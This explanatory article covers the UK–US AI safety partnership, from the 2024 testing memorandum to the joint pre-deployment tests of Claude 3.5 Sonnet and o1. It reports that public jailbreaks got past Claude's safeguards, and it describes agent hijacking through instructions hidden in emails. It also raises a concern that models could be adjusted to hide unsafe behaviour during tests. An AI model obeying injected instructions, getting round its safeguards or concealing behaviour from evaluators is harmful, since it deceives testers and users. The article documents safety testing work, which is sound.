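# The UK–US AI partnership, from the 2024 safety institute agreement to the Tech Prosperity Deal

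## Background: two safety institutes and the models they wanted to test

The UK–US AI partnership consists of the British and American governments' agreements and working arrangements on artificial intelligence since 2024. It began with a memorandum, signed on 1 April 2024, under which their AI safety institutes, small public bodies with technical staff, would test advanced AI models together. On 18 September 2025 the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, which prioritised AI infrastructure, exports and research. Companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside it. The United States paused the deal in December 2025 and briefly kept new American models from British testers in 2026.

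In 2023 Britain had the money and the testers, the United States had most of the companies, and neither country's institute could require companies to hand over their models. That starting point matters for judging how far Britain's alignment with Washington later moved, from shared safety testing to shared industrial and security goals.

### Frontier models and the case for testing them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026. The countries that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 defined the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reproduces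 this definition. The countries also included some narrow systems, which do one specific task, if they could cause serious harm.

British ministers feared that such models could threaten national security, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon (Science|Business, 2024). Developers already ran their own safety tests. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK science ministry's founding paper for the British institute, explained why these were not enough. Companies' tests followed no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require secret information. To judge whether a model gives useful help with a weapon, the tester has to know how people build that weapon, and governments don't share that knowledge.

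In pre-deployment testing, outsiders evaluate a model before its developer releases it, while the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or hold the model back. After release, any problem the testers find is already in the model people are using, and if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall it. But before release only the developer has the model, so testers need the developer's cooperation.

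### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. It needs a set of tasks, a scoring rule, and a baseline to compare the result with.

Suppose an institute wants to know how well a model can break into computers. The staff hide a secret code on each of 40 practice servers and count a task as solved only if the model reports the right code. They also give the same servers to a group of junior security professionals, who find 20 of the codes. This result is the baseline, without which the model's score would mean little.

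The rule must also fix the number of attempts. If the model has a one-in-ten chance of success on each independent attempt at a server, it will solve about 4 of the 40 servers with one attempt at each. With ten attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once on a given server is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so it will solve about 26. The change in the number of attempts moves the same model from far below the human baseline to above it. Two institutes that want to compare results have to agree on such details first, which is why a shared approach to evaluations was among the aims of the 2024 memorandum.

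The UK government listed four areas for the British institute's early evaluations:

- abilities that could help an attacker, such as in cybercrime or in biology and chemistry
- effects on society, including manipulation and bias
- the strength of a system's safeguards and security
- loss of control, meaning abilities such as deceiving human operators or making copies of itself without help

Ministers acknowledged that evaluators may underestimate what a system can do, and called this an open research problem. They also wrote that the institute would not designate any system "safe" or be responsible for decisions to release one, which left companies able to release a system even after a worrying result.

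### From the Atlantic Declaration to Bletchley Park

The two governments shared a technology framework before either had a safety institute. On 8 June 2023, President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an economic partnership, set out in the Biden administration's *The Atlantic Declaration* (2023). It had five pillars, ranging from critical technologies to clean energy and defence, and senior officials from the White House and Downing Street were to meet twice a year to advance it.

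Much of the declaration concerned industry and security. The governments planned to coordinate export controls, to keep their companies' money and expertise from strengthening the armed forces of "countries of concern", and to set up a council of investors to draw private capital into strategic technologies. In the few paragraphs on AI, the two sides promised to speed up their cooperation "with a focus on ensuring the safe and responsible development of the technology", and the United States agreed to send senior people to a summit on AI safety that Sunak was planning. The industrial and security aims that dominated the 2025 deal were therefore already part of the relationship in 2023, though the commitments on AI itself were mostly about safety.

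By then Britain had started building a testing team. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million, and in September it renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 26 October Sunak announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute, as his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, recorded in a letter to a House of Lords committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023). The government launched the institute on 2 November, the second and final day of the summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* lists the United States, Singapore and the London-based laboratory Google DeepMind among the institute's partners.

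The American institute dates from the same week. Biden had just signed an executive order on AI that gave the Department of Commerce new duties. During the summit, the department announced in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) that a new body would support that work, evaluate the most advanced models and coordinate with the British institute. At Bletchley, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also committed to a formal partnership between the two institutes, as she recalled in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo* when she signed the memorandum five months later.

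Both institutes have since changed their names. The British one, UK AISI, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept its initials. The American one, US AISI, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

### Two unequal institutes

| | UK AISI | US AISI |
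|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce |
| Starting point | The Taskforce's existing research team | A new body, whose first director took up the post in February 2024 |
| Staff by October 2024 | Dozens of researchers | Around a dozen |
| Early funding | £100 million for the Taskforce, with a conditional promise of yearly funding to 2030 | Up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024 |
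| Power to demand a model | None | None |

The two institutes formally started within days of each other, but Britain was months ahead because its institute took over a team that was already at work. The plan for the American institute emphasised the strengths of NIST, an old and respected measurement agency, in standards, guidelines and testing environments. Araujo and colleagues found that by October 2024 only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations, though the American institute had the most detailed plans.

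The British institute had more money than the American one, though how much more depends on how one counts. The £100 million went to a Taskforce that also had other jobs, such as finding uses for AI in public services, and those jobs stayed with the ministry. The government then promised to repeat the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, if the institute could show that it still needed that much. Araujo and colleagues list the British budget more cautiously, as £100 million until 2030. Even this lowest estimate comes to about £15 million a year, well above the American sum.

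Congress funded the US institute several months after its launch, providing "up to $10 million" according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. Senators of both parties welcomed the money. But in the same year Congress cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10 percent, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), and the agency was already struggling to repair its buildings. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, complained in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) that the institute sat in a leaky building and had a smaller announced budget than any of its peers, although the US invests the most in AI. The group, which was lobbying for more money, admitted that the national figures were not strictly comparable.

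### Access by consent

Neither institute was a regulator. The British government said this of its own institute in the founding paper. A government department created the American institute without authorisation from Congress, according to the same advocacy group's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*. The US government did have one legal power that the British government lacked. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on industry and national defence, to make companies share AI test results with the government. That choice drew many critics, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*. But the duty to report results did not require companies to let government scientists test the models themselves.

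Both institutes therefore depended on voluntary access. Earlier in 2023 Sunak had announced that leading AI companies had pledged to give the Taskforce priority access to their systems. The founding paper said only that the government would "seek" the same for the institute. On the day of the launch Sunak confirmed a deal to test models before release, as Landi reported in *AI Safety Institute will make UK a ‘global hub’, Rishi Sunak says* (2023). The deal was a political agreement, and a company could have withdrawn from it without breaking the law.

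Araujo and colleagues think that being part of government helped the institutes persuade companies to agree to testing, because companies that refused could expect tougher rules later. The companies would also get tests that drew on knowledge they could not get elsewhere. Neither motive guarantees that a tester sees a given model, or sees it early enough to matter. The arrangement has nevertheless lasted. In 2026 the AI Security Institute still advertises "priority access to top models", and CAISSI's remit, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, rests on voluntary agreements.

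OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American, and Google DeepMind, though founded in London, belongs to Google. Those companies, or the US government, which has jurisdiction over them, could therefore leave even the best British testing team with nothing to test. The United States had the companies but only a tiny institute to examine their models. Each side had something the other wanted, which made a partnership attractive in 2024. Britain's advantage was less secure, because Congress could close the gap in money and staff with one generous budget, while Britain had no comparable way to acquire a company like OpenAI.

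### Why a memorandum and not a treaty

The governments put their partnership into a memorandum of understanding (MOU), which states what they intend to do but does not bind them in law. Jill Barrett, a former legal counsellor at the Foreign Office, told MPs that a text, even one called an MOU, is a treaty if the parties intend it to bind them under international law (Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, *The Scrutiny of International Treaties and other international agreements*, 2022).

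Lawyers therefore signal the intention through the wording. Hill (2024), in *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*, a set of slides by a treaty lawyer who advises the Foreign Office, gives "will" as the non-binding counterpart of "shall", and "participants" as that of "parties". The US State Department, however, warns in its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* that "will" can still express a binding commitment, and recommends "intend to" instead. The UK government's summary of the 2024 memorandum, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), uses "intend to" repeatedly.

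Barrett told the MPs that a government might prefer a non-binding text because the subject is technical and needs frequent updates, the contents are confidential, or the document only sets a framework for cooperation. All of these reasons fit AI testing, where methods quickly become outdated and results can involve national security and trade secrets. She also said a government might want to avoid scrutiny by Parliament, a reason she approved of less.

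Treaties get much more parliamentary scrutiny than MOUs. Ministers must normally lay a treaty that needs ratification before both Houses for 21 sitting days, and the Commons can delay ratification indefinitely by repeatedly voting against it. Ministers need not notify Parliament of an MOU at all, according to the UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*. Baroness Chapman, a Foreign Office minister, confirmed in a written answer, *Treaties* (2026), that the government treats MOUs like any other expression of its policy and keeps some confidential. Donelan did report the AI memorandum to the Commons, in *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), fifteen days after signing it.

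American law requires more. A 2022 amendment to the Case-Zablocki Act requires the State Department to send Congress non-binding texts that could have a significant effect on foreign policy, and to publish many of them, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains. Congress does not vote on these texts, however, and the president can conclude them without the Senate approval that a treaty requires.

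Either government could therefore stop carrying out an AI memorandum without breaking international law, damaging only its reputation and the relationship. A treaty would have made withdrawal harder, but it would not by itself have given British testers access to any models, because the models belonged to companies that would not have been parties to it.

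## The April 2024 memorandum and the search for access to models

Michelle Donelan travelled to the United States to sign the memorandum with Gina Raimondo on 1 April 2024, and it took effect immediately. The UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024) and the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* are almost identical press releases, and both promise that the institutes will "work seamlessly" together. The commitments were loose, and none gave British testers access to a model before its release.

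### What the governments published

Neither government appears to have published the memorandum. The UK government published a short note that "summarises key elements" of the text, and has not updated the publication page since 2 April 2024. Donelan's written statement on the UK Parliament website repeats the note's list of joint activities almost word for word, and the American press release adds no further terms. By contrast, the White House has published the text of the Tech Prosperity Deal in its *Memorandum of Understanding*.

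The full 2024 text may therefore include details the summary omits, such as rules for handling secret material. But ministers publicized neither a budget nor a guaranteed right to test new models, and they probably would have if they had won either.

### The terms one by one

The institutes aimed for an "interoperable programme of work". Each would keep its own staff and priorities, but their methods would be compatible enough for one to use the other's results. They planned to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and processes. Their staff needed to agree on the details of each test and use compatible software. In May 2024 the British institute released the code of Inspect, its platform for running evaluations, as UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* announced. If both institutes use such a platform, an American tester can rerun a British test and get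 a comparable score. The institutes could do most of this work without any company's consent, but they also needed models to test.

The only term with a number was the institutes' intention to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. This was a low bar, because anyone can use such a model by opening an account or, if the developer has published the weights, by downloading it. The institutes could meet the target even if every company refused to cooperate. A test of a public model also comes too late for the developer to hold the model back. The British institute could already do this work alone. In May 2024 it released results for five publicly available models, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). It had run those tests in April, the month of the signing, covering cyber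 attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously.

Testing through an ordinary public account has another weakness. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who asks for help with a weapon may learn how often the model refuses but little about what it knows. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, which covers the safety and performance of a model released in June 2024, describes this problem. Anthropic's own staff used internal research techniques to get answers without refusals. An outsider with a normal account has to trick the model into answering, and if the tricks fail, the test may underestimate the danger. The institutes exceeded their target that autumn, when they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October, as NIST reported.

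The governments described their plans for joint research in broader terms. The institutes would add to scientific knowledge of frontier models and "facilitate sociotechnical policy alignment on AI safety and security", which roughly means that the two countries' policies should move in the same direction and take account of how people use AI as well as how the technology works. The summary lists no research topics. In 2024, alignment with Washington meant coordinating on AI safety. At the signing, Raimondo spoke of staying "aligned and coordinated to the greatest extent possible" as the institutes developed tests and guidelines, and the summary contains no terms on trade, investment or data centres.

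The governments promised less on staff exchanges than their publicity suggested. Their press releases announced "expert personnel exchanges" near the top, but according to the summary, the institutes intended only to "explore" them, which they could do without exchanging any staff. The American institute was so small that lending even one or two people to London would have been a real sacrifice.

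The institutes also intended to share information about all their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The reference to laws is routine, since a memorandum does not permit an agency to disclose state secrets. The reference to contracts mattered more, because it let companies limit what the two governments could tell each other. British testers needed a developer's consent to examine an unreleased model. If the developer required the results to stay within the institute, the testers needed its permission again to send them to Washington, even if both governments wanted them shared. The same applied in reverse to the American institute. Results from unreleased models are the most valuable information the institutes have, and also the information that a company is most likely to restrict.

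The two governments also intended to form similar partnerships with other countries and to work with them on international standards for safety testing. Raimondo expected these partnerships to grow into a global network of government-backed scientific bodies. Two days after the signing, she was due in Belgium for a ministerial meeting of the US–EU Trade and Technology Council. By late May, Donelan had announced a partnership with Canada's AI safety institute. Britain and Australia signed a memorandum in 2026, which the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety* (2026) describes.

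The summary includes no funding or deadline for any of this. It also does not commit the institutes to publishing their results, so they could have carried out the whole programme in private. Most importantly, it gives them no right to see unreleased models, which only the companies could have granted.

### The reception

Donelan called the memorandum "the first agreement of its kind anywhere in the world", according to Claims Journal's *US, Britain Announce Formal Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2024). In the Center for AI Policy's *Statement on the April 2024 US-UK AI Safety Agreement* (2024), executive director Jason Green-Lowe praised the two countries for pooling their expertise and setting a precedent for international cooperation. He added that governments have a responsibility to ensure rigorous testing before companies deploy more sophisticated systems. Many supporters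 of the institutes wanted such testing, but the published terms did not require anyone to test a model before release.

The main criticism that spring was about access to models. MPs and journalists asked whether companies were keeping the promises they had made to Britain in 2023, and the memorandum could do little if they were not.

### The dispute over early access

In June 2023, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that nobody had explained what the companies would share. The phrase could mean a week with an unfinished model or a few hours with a finished one.

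The promise became more specific at Bletchley Park in November. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, later told the Commons committee that nine leading developers had agreed to work with governments to test models for the most extreme risks before deployment. The government told Parliament that this was "truly a game changer" (*Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023, parliamentary proceedings republished on the website Parallel Parliament). By February 2024 the British institute had begun testing. It chose models partly by how much computing power was used to train them and how widely available they would be.

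On 17 April, sixteen days after the signing, Greg Clark, a fellow Conservative who chaired the science and technology committee, asked Donelan in the Commons whether the institute had seen the new models that developers were about to release, and whether developers had made the changes it had asked for. Donelan replied that the institute was testing models both before and after deployment, but she refused to name any because the information was commercially sensitive (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2024).

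Two days later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed testing before release, on its Gemini model, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had not yet given access to any unreleased model. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited the article in its report. Donelan's answer and Politico's story can both be true, since access from one company would be enough to justify her claim that the institute was testing models before deployment, though one is far fewer than the nine companies Clifford had counted.

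The committee published its report on 28 May. The MPs were careful to write "if true", but warned that a lack of access would undermine the institute's mission and public trust. They asked the government to disclose:

- which models the institute had tested before deployment, how it had tested them and what it had found
- whether developers had changed their models as a result, or had refused to
- which models the institute had been unable to obtain, and why

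If a developer had refused access, the MPs wanted the government to name the company and publish its reasons for refusing. Britain had no law to enforce the promise of access, so public embarrassment was one of the few penalties it could impose. This was risky, because a company that ministers had criticised in public might stop cooperating altogether.

### An office in San Francisco

On 20 May Donelan announced that the British institute would open its first overseas office in San Francisco that summer, with a team of technical staff under a research director. The government wanted to get closer to the AI companies, and UKTN (2024), a technology news site, noted that the office would be near OpenAI and Anthropic. The government also hoped to work more closely with the United States, including on joint evaluations, according to Government Technology's *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to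 San Francisco*. The institute wanted to "tap global talent" on both sides of the Atlantic, and a San Francisco office could recruit engineers who would not move to London.

Being near a company probably makes it easier to settle practical questions about a test, such as how long it will last or which version of the model the testers will see, but it does not help if the company has decided not to share a model. Google DeepMind, the only company that had reportedly given early access by April, had its headquarters in London, but one case is weak evidence that distance kept other companies from giving access.

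### Anthropic shares a model

A month later, on 21 June, a second company, Anthropic, released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and disclosed that the British institute had tested a near-final version before the launch. The British institute then shared its results with the American institute under a memorandum of understanding, which Anthropic credited to the partnership announced that April. This was the first public evidence that the arrangement was working roughly as its supporters had hoped.

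Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, described the company's disclosure as a rare move. He understood that the institute had so far received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which meant that OpenAI and Meta had still not shared theirs seven months after the Bletchley summit.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, questioned how much the British testers had been able to do. It noted that Anthropic had described its techniques for getting past refusals as internal, and inferred that the institute had received only the shallowest kind of access. If so, the testers could have missed dangerous abilities that users would discover later, with more time and better methods. Anthropic did not describe the terms of access, so the argument relies on what the company left out. The public could not check it because Anthropic's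 document gives neither the length of the British test nor its results.

### The American agreements of August 2024

On 29 August the American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company's memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also research how to evaluate and reduce risks together. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that these agreements, like the memorandum between the governments, were not legally binding.

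Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the companies signed amid growing pressure for regulation, including a controversial AI bill in California. Voluntary testing would have been an easy way for them to show that they didn't need new laws, though the timing alone does not prove that this was their motive.

The American announcement mentioned Britain once, saying that the US institute planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements "in close collaboration with its partners at the U.K. AI Safety Institute". This gave British experts a part in advising the companies. It probably also eased the problem with contracts, because the institutes could hardly advise a company together unless it let them compare findings. But the announcement included no promise that OpenAI or Anthropic would give models to Britain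 directly. British testers who relied on this route would depend on the American institute to keep inviting them.

The agreements also show that Washington could get such commitments much more easily than London. Despite its small staff and late start, the American institute had a written framework with two leading developers within seven months of its first director's arrival. In January 2025 the British government was still working to secure access agreements with frontier developers, according to a summary of its position by the law firm Wiggin.

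### A new government and the same answer

Labour won the British general election of July 2024 and kept the memorandum in place. The joint test took place that autumn, and in January 2025 the government confirmed that the British institute was still developing its partnership with the American one.

Labour wanted to change the institute's legal position. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, it promised binding requirements for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI systems, along with a stronger role for the institute. Ministers reminded MPs of these promises in February 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The government also planned to give the institute a basis in law to strengthen its role in *voluntary* collaboration with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee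 report* (2025). Such a law would make the institute harder to abolish, but a company could still refuse to hand over a model. Ministers left the details of the binding requirements to a consultation that they promised to publish shortly.

They made these promises in their reply to Clark's committee, more than seven months after the MPs had asked for a list of models. The government did not provide one. It said that the institute was working with several developers, but that it could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive, according to Burges Salmon, another law firm. Donelan had given the same reason in April 2024. The policy was still in place in January 2026, when a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let the institute test their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The technology minister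 Kanishka Narayan answered that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

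## The joint tests of 2024 and 2025

Ministers refused to list the models the British institute had tested, but in late 2024 the two institutes published detailed results from their pre-release tests of two of them, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025 the testers concentrated on finding weaknesses in the companies' safeguards and getting them fixed. Most of what the public learned about that work came from the companies.

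The 2024 tests were only partly joint. In their technical report on the Claude test, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explained that each institute ran its own tests, and that they worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) called the testing parallel.

### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released the upgraded model on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their results on 19 November. They said they had access for "a limited period" before the release but did not give the number of days. In that time, staff ran trial versions of their tests, found and fixed faults in the set-up that were limiting the model's performance, and then ran the full set. They compared the model with the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o.

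In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, meaning it could act on a computer as well as answer questions. The testers' software sent the model a task, then used an isolated machine to run each command the model proposed and sent back the output, until the model finished or ran out of steps.

The tests covered four domains. In biology, the American institute used 1,166 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research from LAB-Bench, a public collection that includes scores from PhD-level experts. Claude did clearly worse than the experts at planning gene cloning, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures. It did about as well at reading tables, and slightly better at working with DNA and protein sequences when it could use software tools. The British institute did not publish its biology results. The American questions dealt with ordinary research,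 not knowledge of weapons, so the public learned very little about the danger that had worried British ministers most.

Both institutes tested the model's hacking skills with challenges that involve finding a hidden code. The American team used Cybench, a set of 40 public challenges from professional-level competitions. The British team used 47 challenges, including 32 it had developed privately, partly so that the model could not have seen the answers in its training data. British experts rated the difficulty of each challenge. The "technical non-expert" level suits someone like a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and the "apprentice" level suits someone with one to three years of professional security experience.

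To test software and AI development skills, the American institute gave Claude nine tasks in which it had to make another AI model better or faster. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% meant matching the best human result. British testers used a wider mix of software and reasoning tasks that took human experts between five minutes and 20 hours.

Only the safeguards tests produced a plainly worrying result. Both institutes tried jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The American team found that publicly known jailbreaks got Claude to comply with most of the team's harmful requests. The British team, which had consulted the Home Office on some of its test requests, concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Both noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models. They tested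 only the protections built into the model, not the other measures a company can take against misuse.

The main scores from the Claude test, and from the o1 test that followed in December, were:

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK hacking, technical non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
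| UK hacking, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US AI development | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The institutes' reports occasionally give inconsistent figures. The o1 report puts o1's score on the apprentice tasks at 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results. The Claude report gives the best comparison model's score for AI development as 48% in one place and 46% in another.

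### What a score of 32.5% means

The American institute gave Claude ten attempts at each of the 40 hacking challenges, with up to 100 messages per attempt. It counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Claude solved 13 challenges (32.5%), and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%).

A difference of one challenge is far too small to rank the models. The institutes reported a standard error with their scores, which estimates how much a result might vary with a different sample of tasks. For 13 successes out of 40, it is about 7.5 percentage points, or three challenges. The British apprentice result has the same problem. There were 14 tasks at that level, so 36% against 29% means five successes against four. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a summary for general readers, listed both comparisons among its key findings, though it warned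 that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

Claude's average success rate on a single attempt was 26.5%. It solved eight of the 40 challenges on every attempt and 27 on none, so ten attempts helped it much less than they would have if each had an independent 26.5% chance of success. In the original competitions, the first human team to solve each challenge took between two minutes and almost 25 hours. No model in the test solved a challenge that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes, and Claude solved the 75-minute challenge on only two of its ten attempts. In October 2024, Claude could reliably do hacking tasks that took a good human team a few minutes, but it failed at nearly all those that took an hour.

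### Testing o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their results on 18 December. The institutes again had a "limited period" of access before the release. This time they tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, but not its safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote in the technical report that they had received an early version of o1 without all the protections planned for the public one. This version had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so the testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors.

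Specialists from other parts of the government helped the American institute, which was too small to have their expertise in-house. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, those from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking tests, and those from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

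On the American hacking challenges, o1 solved 18 out of 40, including everything that any of the four comparison models solved and three cryptography challenges that none of them did. On the British challenges, it did worse than the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet at both of the main difficulty levels. The American results alone might have led a government to conclude that o1 was a step up in hacking ability, and the British results alone that it was slightly weaker than a model already on sale. With both sets, the institutes could conclude that o1 was roughly level with existing models, except in cryptography.

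This is the best argument in the 2024 reports for testing a model twice with different tasks. It is a weaker argument for having two institutes, since one well-funded institute could have run both sets of tasks, though in 2024 the private British tasks and the American agencies' experts belonged to different governments.

In biology, o1 scored below the human experts in four of the five categories and about the same at reading tables. When the testers took its most common answer from 20 tries, it matched the experts at planning gene cloning. The American team also rewrote some multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones, and scores generally fell. Part of a model's multiple-choice score probably comes from ruling out wrong options, which would not help someone working in a laboratory.

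### The limits of the tests

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a comparison model in the o1 test, so the institutes scored it twice within about two months. Its score for AI development fell from 57% to 49%, while its score rose from 36% to 46% on the British apprentice tasks and from 32.5% to 35% on the American hacking challenges. The model was nominally the same, but the tests had changed. For example, the American team had doubled the number of attempts at each AI development task and allowed more messages per attempt, and the British apprentice set had shrunk from 14 tasks to 13. Chance also played a part. These shifts are as large as many of the gaps between competing models, so readers should treat any gap of less than about ten points in the table as unproven.

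Both reports list many limitations, most of which concern elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability. The testers had little time and tried only one basic design for the agent software. UK AISI noted that fixing two faults in its tools had raised Claude's hacking scores, which suggested that more fixes might raise them further. It also said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's hacking abilities. The institutes spent much less on running the models than it would have cost to hire people for the same tasks, so someone with a bigger budget might draw out more ability.

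These problems mostly lead the tests to underestimate a model's ability, by an amount that depends on the model. Cutting Claude's budget from 100 messages to 50 lowered its score on the American hacking challenges by less than one percentage point, so a larger budget would probably not have helped it much. But o1 was still solving new challenges near the end of its budget, when the other models had levelled off, so the cap may have hidden some of its ability. On one British set of tasks with deliberately faulty tools, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts and its predecessor, o1-preview, in 73%. The early version of o1 used in the tests had trouble with tools, which may explain at least some of that gap.

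The companies also controlled the conditions of access. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that British officials had originally asked for the models' weights, which would have let them run the models on secure government computers. The companies considered this unacceptable, and the officials dropped the request once it was clear they could test the models through a chat interface. The British testers therefore worked on the companies' machines, where employees might watch. Some researchers worried that a company could then adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour during the tests. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests or make individual testers identify themselves.

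The scores are long out of date. The AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that the pace was increasing. The British tests of 2024 included only a handful of tasks at practitioner level or above, which was enough for the models of the time but would be of little use for testing current ones.

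### Three teams, one model

In the Claude and o1 tests, the institutes avoided the basic question of whether they would get the same score if both ran the same test on the same model. The 2024 memorandum's plan for an "interoperable" programme of work depended on matching scores, but a small exercise that autumn showed that the scores often differed.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies like the British and American ones, held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. In the weeks before it, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. According to the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they chose standard public tests, some of them too easy to separate the best models, because they wanted to learn how to test together rather than learn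 about Llama.

On a set of grade-school maths problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and let it reason in writing before answering. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, yet the American team got a score of 96.4% and the Singaporean team 89.9%. The teams shared their code and records and found that the 6.5-point gap arose because they had set different limits on the length of the model's output and their software extracted the final answer in different ways. Once they had fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The British score was 94.8%.

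A reading-comprehension test produced a larger gap that no bug could explain. The American team scored 82.7, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the British team 73.3, on a scale that rewards accurate and complete answers. The American team had spent longer refining its instructions and had let the model reason before answering, while the other two had used basic instructions. None of the scores is wrong, but they measure the model's performance under different conditions. In a safety test, if a dangerous ability appears only with careful prompting, a team that puts in less effort will miss it and report a safer-looking model.

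The American institute also tested Llama in 14 languages and found that it performed much better in English than in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The members thought native speakers in other countries could help design fairer tests, which neither the UK nor the US could easily do alone.

To avoid such discrepancies, the members discussed registering the details of an experiment before running it and agreeing how to report negative results. Both practices are common in medical research, but they take time, and pre-deployment testers have little. In the Claude test, British and American staff ran different tasks, which probably gave broader coverage than repeating each other's would have, but meant that neither checked the other's scores.

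### What working together added

The American team rebuilt the hacking challenges and the AI development tasks to run on Inspect, the British institute's testing platform. This was a step towards the compatible methods promised in the memorandum.

The two institutes came closest to working as a single team in an exercise on agent hijacking. US AISI published the results on 17 January 2025 in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which now carries the institute's newer name, CAISI, adopted that June. Agent hijacking happens when someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of doing what its user wants. The testers used a simulated office and an agent based on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that best resisted such attacks in an existing public test.

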